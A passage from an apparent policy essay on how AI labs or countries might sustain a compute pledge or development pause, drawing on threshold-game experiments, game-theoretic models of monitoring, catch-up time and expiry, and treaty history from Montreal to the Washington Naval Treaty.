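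A refund alone gives a player who expects failure no positive reason to contribute. A *refund bonus* is meant to supply one. If a sponsor promises every signatory half a unit when a threshold of five is missed, each lab does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. All five then sign, and the sponsor pays nothing. If one lab refused, however, the sponsor would owe the other four their bonuses. With a threshold of four, a lab could still free-ride despite the bonus. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, says that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments, though Tabarrok invented the mechanism and helped to run the tests. For a compute pledge, someone would still have to provide a bonus large enough to matter to a frontier lab.

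### Money-back guarantees in the laboratory

Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 sessions with students at two Canadian universities. In each session, ten students received 10 tokens each per round and privately decided how many to contribute, usually for 25 rounds. If the group reached a threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, every player received the same reward. If it fell short, players lost their contributions in some sessions and got them back in others. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and the researchers set the exchange rate so that a typical payoff would be about 28 Canadian dollars.

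The guarantee made the most difference at the highest threshold. Each row shows one session in which students could contribute any part of their tokens.

| Reward per player | Money-back guarantee | Average group contribution, last five rounds | Rounds reaching 75 tokens, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | Yes | 73.8 | 2 |
| 10 | Yes | 65.9 | 3 |
| 22.5 | No | 31.1 | 0 |
| 22.5 | Yes | 72.2 | 10 |
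| 32.5 | No | 3.6 | 4 |
| 32.5 | Yes | 75.7 | 9 |

Without a guarantee, contributions mostly collapsed. With one, groups stayed close to the threshold but reached it in only 24 of 100 rounds. Near misses are a problem for a pledge, because one with an 80 percent threshold would restrain nobody if labs with only 79 percent of compute signed it. Across all sessions, Cadsby and Maynes estimate that the guarantee raised a group's average contribution over the last five rounds by about 60 tokens when the threshold was 75 tokens, 24 when it was 50, and a statistically insignificant 7 when it was 25. Raising the threshold reduced contributions when players could lose their tokens, but had no significant effect when they could not. A conditional pledge can therefore probably sustain a higher threshold than an unconditional one.

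An earlier experiment by Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, published in 1989, used groups of four and minimums of 108, 216 and 248 tokens. Contributions above the minimum brought further benefits. Without a guarantee, the size of the minimum made little difference in the later rounds. With a guarantee, groups did much better at the middle minimum and especially at the high one. Cadsby and Maynes point out that the net reward rose with the minimum, from 5.4 to 10.8 to 12.4 tokens per person, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger reward.

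Their own results support this explanation. With a guarantee and a 50-token threshold, groups succeeded in 7 of 25 rounds when the reward was 7.5 tokens and in 15 of 25 when it was 30. When rewards were low, group contributions stayed just below the threshold as players tried to get away with giving less. Groups also abandoned successful arrangements, especially uneven ones, presumably because some members wanted the others to contribute more. A pledge among unequal labs could break down in the same way.

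Groups also gave more and succeeded more often when members could contribute part of their tokens, perhaps because an equal split offered an obvious target. In the more successful sessions, 68 percent of players started at or close to an equal share. This is a modest argument for a growth limit over a complete pause. But five labs of different sizes have no equally obvious split, and may argue about whether a fair limit sets the same ceiling or the same percentage cut for each lab.

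### Uncertain thresholds

Unlike the students, who always knew how many tokens they needed, labs do not know how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that preventing one is worth 5 units to each lab and that a lab still gives up 2 units by holding back. If everyone knows that four labs must hold back, the fourth lab to do so gives up 2 units and gains 5. If the necessary number is equally likely to be anything from one to five, each additional lab raises the chance of success by only 20 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit. Each lab then loses more from restraint than it gains, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the first column of the payoff table.

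Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a similar pattern in laboratory games about climate catastrophe. Groups usually avoided disaster when they knew the exact threshold, and usually failed when they knew only a range.

A subscription threshold can give labs a definite number of signatures to aim for, although it can't determine how much restraint is enough. It provides that target only if its wording is exact. If a pledge took effect when "most leading developers" had joined, each lab would have to guess whether its own signature mattered.

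### What student experiments can show about firms

Experiments like these are good at isolating the effect of one rule. If students struggle to reach a threshold with identical payoffs and a full refund, we should not expect a pledge among unequal rivals to form on its own. The success rates are weak evidence of how AI labs would behave, because a student could lose only a few dollars, while a lab's directors may be risking the company.

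The labs have some advantages over the students. There are only a few labs, and their leaders can negotiate openly, which the students could not do. But the labs' problem is harder in other ways. The students had up to 25 rounds to learn from failure, and they all valued success equally because the researchers told them what it was worth. Labs disagree about the danger and may get only one serious attempt. The experiments also did not test cheating after entry, because a player could not take back tokens once the group had reached the threshold.

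*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* provides some evidence from outside the classroom. In a university fundraising campaign that approached 3,000 households, a refund offer increased contributions. Announcing that the university already had 67 percent of its target, instead of 10 percent, increased them nearly sixfold. Households are not companies either, but the results suggest that refunds can work outside a game and that early signatures from large labs could do a lot to attract others.

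A refund has to be reliable, though. In an experiment described by the American Economic Association, sellers who could choose whether to honour a money-back guarantee honoured only 17 percent of requests. A conditional pledge avoids this problem as long as labs make no sacrifice before it takes effect. If a lab cancels a chip order while it waits for the others, no clause in the pledge can restore its place in the queue.

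### How much a common limit could be worth

The experiments suggest that the size of the reward matters a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a rough estimate for AI labs. Three identical labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. They are passing through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Reaching the end sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab maximises

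e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*),

where *H* is the industry's total hazard, *T* is the month the lab finishes, *r* is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the company is worth without it.

| Scenario | Compute share for capability research | Length of period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
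| One lab slows to 0.06%, the others choose freely | 35% at the other two | About 20 at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan's formula for finishing dates gives the figure of about 20 months. Near-total restraint by one lab achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction from a common rule, so most of the benefit depends on the other two labs joining.

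In the model, labs race because each requires a much larger reduction in risk to accept a month of delay than the three would require if they decided together. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts that total by at least 0.083, while three labs deciding together accept it for a cut of 0.0025, which is 33 times smaller. Nearly all of the difference comes from competition for the prize. A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning, but if all three slow down equally, each still has a one-in-three chance. A subscription threshold is useful because it lets labs offer to slow down without first falling behind their rivals.

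The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The 69 months are a result of the model and describe a near-complete halt. The five-lab pledge is much milder, so the row with at most 12 months of delay is a better guide to what it could achieve, though even that may be too high.

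If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it substantially, to 3.8 percent. If the dangerous period would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. But the calibration fails when the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent. The model also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs and assumes that the danger ends when the period does. Both assumptions make a very long delay more attractive than it would be to a real company.

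In this model, promises about safety spending reduce the chance of catastrophe much less on their own than with a common rule on capability research. If every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute but remains free to race, it also raises its capability share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the chance falls to 4 percent.

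Because Gan's labs are identical, none of them loses its place in the race under a common rule. In the five-lab example, the common ceiling gradually erases A's lead. In Gan's contest, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent for a lab level with them, which gives some idea of what A might lose. A leader would want the drop in risk to be worth more than those 22 percentage points, or would demand a higher ceiling before signing.

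Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common research share would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A subscription threshold does not change that conclusion. It can get all three labs to join at once, but each will stay only if it expects the others to notice a breach and respond in time.

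## Formal models of how long a pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long the threat of discovery can sustain a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their best systems, and either could start again in secret. Monitoring deters this at first, but the amount needed rises every month until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the pause.

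In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race through the dangerous period described earlier. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers that to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27 percent. The follower's participation therefore adds little in the first year, but it matters after that because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent.

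### Why the response window shrinks

A simple formula approximates the follower's catch-up time. Suppose its own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and ideas borrowed from the leader close a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

If borrowed ideas initially contribute about four times as much as the follower's own research, the follower takes about 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

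A pause freezes both countries' capabilities but not their stocks of chips. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A country that breaks the pause later therefore has more compute to close the same gap. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two, a change that comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal.

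In Gan's main example, a country can restart its own programme immediately, so the response window equals the catch-up time. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began in month 12.

### Four payoffs and a critical window

In the example, survival is worth 1 unit to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them gets away with a breach. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 units and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

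| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a pause is a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that discovers a breach does better by restarting training (a payoff of 1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible.

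Suppose monitoring would uncover a breach at an average rate of *m* findings per month. Over a response window of *w* months, it misses the breach with probability e^(−*mw*). A cheat gets 3.2 if the other country misses the breach and 1.0 if it finds out, so cheating does not pay when

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or *mw* ≥ 0.383. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

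Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Gain over racing, before that cost |
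|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breach after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

Deterrence in this sense is a weak standard. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a breach on the first day would go undetected about half the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either would accept. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium under the agreement, so a country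 that merely expected its rival to cheat would cheat too.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

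Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

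The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Semafor describes as temporary, would last five years. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the baseline of Gan's game. To hold for five years, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring, or terms that slowed the growth of compute. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of verification at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of each new data centre's price. Nobody can convert this seemingly low figure into the units of Gan's game.

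Close rivals catch up sooner. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, was still six months behind and could not borrow ideas, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the baseline monitoring cost. AI companies may be even closer to each other. In the five-lab example, B has five-sixths of A's compute. If B were two months behind A, it would catch up in just under two months by Gan's formula, even without any of A's ideas. With Gan's payoffs, a pause could then begin only if monitoring cost less than about 28 percent of the baseline figure, so a pledge among labs probably needs nearly continuous reporting from its first day.

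### Short terms, renewed after inspection

An expiry date can protect a party against a breach that nobody detects. In Gan's model, the leader is still ahead when it restarts if

min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < catch-up time,

where *D* is the time needed to detect the breach, *ℓ* is the time needed to respond, and *R* is the remaining term. The leader restarts when it has answered an alarm or when the pause expires, whichever comes first. If the remaining term is shorter than catch-up time, the follower cannot overtake it before expiry, even if monitoring fails completely.

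In Gan's scenario, this limits a single pause to less than 12 months. In an 18-month pause, a country that cheated from the first day could reach the frozen frontier at month 12 and spend the next six months ahead. If it began cheating after about month 8, the pause would expire before it caught up.

The parties can extend a short pause by renewing it, provided that each term is shorter than the catch-up time on the day it begins. Six-month terms meet this condition for two years. The fifth term, beginning at month 24, would be slightly too long because catch-up time would have fallen to 5.74 months.

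The inspection before each renewal is essential. If inspectors miss a breach, the cheat starts the next term partway to the frontier, so three six-month terms are no safer than one 18-month term. Even a cheat that never overtakes the leader can narrow the leader's advantage.

Gan warns that his game does not assign payoffs to every way an agreement can expire. The payoff of 3.2 assumes that a cheat has time to pull ahead, so it does not apply if the agreement expires first. He also does not solve the game for repeated renewals, though he suggests that they could make cooperation easier by giving the parties more future cooperation to lose. The restart condition therefore supports the claim that short terms limit the damage, but it does not show that the parties would keep renewing them.

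### The trouble with a known last day

The incentive to comply also weakens as a fixed end date approaches. Suppose that a lab gains 2 units by breaking a pledge for one month, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the others find out at the end of that month and abandon the pledge. Each remaining month of the pledge is worth 5 units to the lab. If *n* months remain after the month of cheating, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 × *n*, or *n*/2. The lab gains by cheating when *n* is less than four, so in an 18-month pledge every lab cheats in months 15 to 18. Those months are then worth nothing, so a lab in month 14 has no future cooperation to lose and cheats as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward unravelling*.

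The argument fails for labs that prefer to comply as long as their rivals do, since they gain nothing by cheating in the last month. It also applies less directly to Gan's agreement, which deters breaches through monitoring and the threat of a restart rather than through the value of later terms. Even there, monitoring has less time to catch a breach near the end. At the monitoring rate needed on the first day, the chance of a finding within the last two months is only about 6 percent. A two-month head start is also worth much less than a full breakout, but because Gan's model uses fixed payoffs, it can't be used to determine whether this smaller gain outweighs the lower chance of a finding.

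The prospect of renewal can stop the unravelling, because a lab caught breaching the limit in the final month would also lose the next term. Suppose every term lasts *L* months and each renewal has probability *r*. The expected cooperation after the current term is then *Lr*/(1 − *r*) months, which must be at least four in this example. That requires a renewal probability of about 18 percent with 18-month terms and 40 percent with six-month terms. Short terms limit what a hidden breach can achieve, but they work only if the labs seriously expect to renew.

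### What happens to the stored-up compute

In the five-lab example, the largest run could jump about fourfold at expiry, from 2.8 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. If the largest known data centre had grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it would need about 55 days for the larger run at the chip speed assumed earlier. Unless a duty of notice outlasts the ceiling, the other labs might not know that the run had started.

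A known expiry date also gives each lab a reason to stockpile chips. Gan's model leaves this out, because compute in the model grows at the same rate whatever the parties agree. A limit on chip purchases would slow the growth of compute, which would reduce the overhang and lengthen the response window. But it would also hurt the labs' ordinary business, since they use the same chips to serve customers.

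Economists disagree about whether overhang makes a pause counterproductive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if safety research makes no progress. The lab resumes with more compute, so it spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab waits with a dangerous model already in use.

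This result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the monthly danger of training stronger models. If a sudden jump leaves people too little time to notice problems, the danger could rise faster than the speed of development, and catching up could cancel the benefit of the pause. The model provides no evidence on whether this would happen, so it seems prudent to avoid a fourfold jump if a gradual increase has few drawbacks.

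### Sudden expiry, stepped release and default renewal

With a *sudden expiry*, every limit ends on the same day. With a *stepped release*, the ceiling rises quickly but in stages. If the ceiling doubled every two months after month 18, it would meet the unrestrained trend about six and a half months later. With *default renewal*, the pledge continues unless enough parties vote to end it.

| | Sudden expiry | Stepped release | Default renewal for another 18 months |
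|---|---|---|---|
| Limit just after month 18 | None | 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, doubling every two months | 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, doubling every year |
| Trend ÷ ceiling when the limit ends | 4.0 | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| Temptation to cheat near the end | High | Falls as the ceiling nears the trend | Low if labs expect further renewals |
| Main cost | A sudden jump in training runs | About six more months of restraint | A growing overhang |

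A stepped release addresses both overhang and unravelling. By its last month, the ceiling is almost as high as the run a lab would do anyway, so the lab would gain very little by cheating. If progress had slowed to unrestrained growth of 2.5-fold a year, the same schedule would close the gap in about five weeks.

Default renewal removes the known last day but makes the eventual ending harder. Another 18 months would increase the gap from fourfold to almost sixteenfold, and the response window would keep shrinking. The chance of renewal also depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of the five labs independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting each renewal. If all five must agree, a renewal succeeds 59 percent of the time, and a six-month pledge has only a 21 percent chance of lasting two years. If four votes are enough, those figures rise to 92 and 78 percent, but the labs would then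 have to decide whether a lab that voted no was still bound.

For a pledge like the one in the example, six-month terms that continue by default after a clean inspection look better than a single 18-month term. After the last term, the ceiling should rise in steps. The parties would need to agree on the schedule for these steps at the outset, because a lab with spare chips has little reason to accept one once the ceiling has expired.

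### Promising both a risk limit and a delay limit

An expiry date limits how long the parties will wait, but they may also want to limit how much risk they take. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan tests whether anyone can guarantee both limits. The *risk ceiling* caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and the *development deadline* requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without the deadline, a rival could overtake the parties. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so a guarantee has to hold for every level of productivity that the parties cannot rule out.

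With no safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from its use alone, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. Safety research must halve this hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the lab devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to his scenario, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months in total. If the productivity of safety research is below 57 percent (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

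Gan finds a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unknown whether any plan does. Under Gan's plan, the lab spends a year using all its compute for safety research. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research, so the added compute does not become an overhang. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed benchmark.

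Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at only 13 percent of five years' service value because full service resumes afterwards, but few companies would survive that long without revenue. If the parties could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a milder plan would reduce the five-year value by 4.1 percent, but would still reduce the value of the first two years by about half.

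The plan also relies on safety research from early models to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models improve, productivity must be more than twice the theoretical minimum for the plan to work, and that required level is higher than the fitted value.

When productivity is too low to satisfy both limits, one has to be relaxed. Gan's risk ceiling would delay development by as much as 25 months at half the fitted productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. A limit on the share of compute for capability research instead fixes the dates in advance but leaves the risk uncertain.

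The best time to pause depends on the same unknowns. At the fitted productivity, a 12-month pause with extra safety research helps most at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9.2. This partly supports the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is more useful later, but only when both conditions hold.

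A risk ceiling can also backfire if a rival ignores it. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a ceiling binding only the leader lowers the risk from the leader's own systems but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling delays the leader most when capabilities are already high, so an unrestrained follower catches up at the most dangerous point. Compute floors that leave 5 percent of compute for capability research lower the global chance to 41 percent because they spread the delay over the whole period. A risk ceiling is therefore a poor choice for a pledge that excludes a strong competitor.

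### Limits that change as the parties learn

A pause that ends on a fixed date cannot adjust to what people learn during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that are both still learning whether a technology is dangerous. They learn by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays its benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator. It may also care less about harm to others or expect an outsized share of the gains.

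Their solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator uses what it has learned so far to set the highest level the technology may reach. The firm may stay below that level without penalty, but going above it is prohibitively expensive. The limit follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A forerunner, the adaptive hard quota in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), is also a cap the regulator adjusts as it learns.

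Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better result in the worst case. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can do no better than choose the path directly. If the firm knows more and goes slower than the limit, it does so because waiting might reveal bad news, and this caution helps the public too. For a finite set of technology levels, they also prove that this is the only rule with that guarantee that is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator would never later want to replace it.

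This favours a stepped release in which each increase depends on test results and inspections, not only on the date. The same conclusion holds when waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. But the proof assumes one regulator that can impose the limit on one firm that has no competitor to take advantage of a delay. Labs making a voluntary pledge would have to give that power to a review body. They might not accept a lower ceiling from it after buying chips for a larger run.

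### How much depends on one group's judgments

The one year a rival would need to catch up, the 18 months of full-speed development and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are all judgments the AI Futures Project made in a worked example. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, and he says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control.

Some of these choices barely change how long cooperation lasts. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, cooperation lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. Other choices shorten cooperation by several months. If the leader would win 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. If the leader could gain a decisive advantage with a year's worth of secret full-speed progress, its temptation to cheat would end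 cooperation in month 12.4.

The game uses milder risks than Gan's simulation, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the game uses the simulation's risks instead, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause eventually makes that threat credible, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but pausing brings less benefit. Cooperation then lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

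Many people would put the risk at or below that lower level. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods from his scenario, so they cannot directly replace his figure. But they suggest that a country or company with an ordinary view of the danger might refuse to pay for the monitoring that a pause requires.

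In the model, being overtaken is also a strategic loss in itself. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing from this breach. Gan's deadline for cooperation applies when a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the country holding it could attack or coerce the other.

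The benefits of a long pause depend on an equally strong assumption, that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the period. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it also completes the period, the chance of catastrophe under a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

Month 18.9 is therefore no basis for choosing an expiry date. The finding that the response window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only a fixed gap, growing compute and a rival able to do some research of its own. In every case Gan tests that starts with a response window, the window is shorter by month 24. If a pledge allows its members to keep adding chips, its inspections should therefore become more frequent, or its terms shorter, over time.

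## Treaty history: entry thresholds and expiry dates

Governments have been writing entry thresholds and end dates into treaties for a century, with far more at stake than the students in the threshold experiments had. A government normally joins a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it, often after a vote in its legislature. Only ratifications count toward the entry threshold, so many governments can sign a treaty without it taking effect.

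### Four rules for entry

| Treaty | What had to happen before it took effect | Who could block it alone | Time from adoption to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption | Anyone with over a third of consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions | Nobody at first, later Russia and Japan | 7 years 2 months |
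| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | Nobody | Under 11 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its entry rule, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 16*, set 1 January 1989 as the earliest start date and based the entry threshold on consumption in 1986. The protocol took effect on that date. The United States had ratified it in April 1988, and the European Community followed in December, two weeks before the start date. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also acted before the protocol took effect. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, after a scientific panel reported that ozone loss was worse than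 expected.

Two details of the treaty would carry over to a compute pledge. First, a regional bloc's ratification did not count in addition to those of its member states, and a pledge would need a similar rule for subsidiaries and joint ventures. Second, according to the treaty text in FCDO (1990), the first limit froze each party's consumption at its 1986 level from the seventh month after entry into force, so no party could get a larger allowance by consuming more while the others ratified. A cap on yearly growth needs a baseline that predates the talks for the same reason.

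### How Russia and Japan acquired a veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries. According to the United Nations treaty record, the second condition for its entry into force was that the countries ratifying it include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A single country could therefore block entry into force only if it produced more than 45 percent of those emissions. The United States, the largest emitter, produced 36 percent, the Sun Journal reported.

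After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries held 64 percent of the emissions that counted toward entry. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* puts Russia's share at 17 percent, so without Russia the total would have fallen to 47, below the threshold. Australia also refused to ratify, which lowered the 64 percent by 2 points and let Japan, with 8.5 percent, block the treaty too.

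Both countries won concessions this way, an example of the hold-out problem described earlier. In the talks of 2001, the other parties let them claim more credit for carbon absorbed by their forests. Japan then ratified in 2002. Russia waited until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin openly linked the two.

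Russia's signature also did very little to restrain emissions. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by about a third since the Soviet collapse. Its emissions still counted for 17 percentage points toward the threshold, even though the limit put no pressure on them. A threshold based on compute has the same defect if it counts labs that the ceiling will not affect for a long time. In the five-lab pledge, E's 10 percent counts toward the threshold from the first day, but the ceiling does not affect E for 14 months.

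The Kyoto Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Only 30 of its 128 parties, all industrialised countries, had binding limits, according to the official press release in Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05*. The European Union had opened its emissions trading system six weeks earlier. Most of the others had lost preparation time, because Kyoto's limits applied to fixed years, 2008 to 2012, however late the protocol started. The Montreal Protocol's first limit was timed from its entry into force. An 18-month compute pledge should count its term the same way. If it expired on a fixed calendar date, a slow signatory could use up most of the term while deciding whether to join.

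A refusal by one of the five labs could also give others a veto. Under a 55 percent threshold, no single lab can block the pledge at first, since the others hold 70 percent even without A. But once A refuses, B and C could each block it, because losing B as well would leave 45 percent and losing C instead would leave 50. To know who can block a pledge, negotiators have to redo the calculation for the most likely refusal.

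### Quick entry in Paris, none for the test ban

The Paris Agreement kept the thresholds of 55 countries and 55 percent of emissions, but based the percentage on the greenhouse gas emissions of all countries. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent, joined in September 2016, and the European Union's ratification took the total past 55 percent a month later. On paper, China and the United States could not have blocked entry into force even together, because the other countries produced about 62 percent.

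Countries probably joined quickly largely because the agreement required little of them. Each party chooses its own target, and the agreement does not oblige it to meet that target. Most had published their plans before the conference ended, so they had few decisions left to make. The American election of November 2016 also gave them a reason to hurry. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so entry into force just before the election kept the United States in for most of the next president's term. The United States left on the first possible day, 4 November 2020. It rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

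The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Several nuclear powers insisted on a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to the rule and refused to sign the treaty. The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia (which withdrew its ratification in 2023) and the United States.

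A named list ensures that the treaty binds no one while an important state stays out. It also gives North Korea the same power over entry into force as the United States. A state that doesn't want the treaty can let others take the blame, since no single ratification would be enough.

While the treaty has waited to enter into force, a preparatory commission has built most of its worldwide network of stations for detecting explosions, and most nuclear powers have stopped testing under their own moratoria. However, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. A compute pledge could similarly start notice and reporting at signature, with only the ceiling waiting for the entry threshold. The labs would then have some practice at checking one another before any of them gave up a training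 run.

### Battleships on the first day after expiry

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The three largest navies accepted tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with Japan at 3, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States abandoned more than ten large ships already under construction. The parties also agreed, with some exceptions, to build no new large ships for ten years, and they later extended this pause to the end of 1936.

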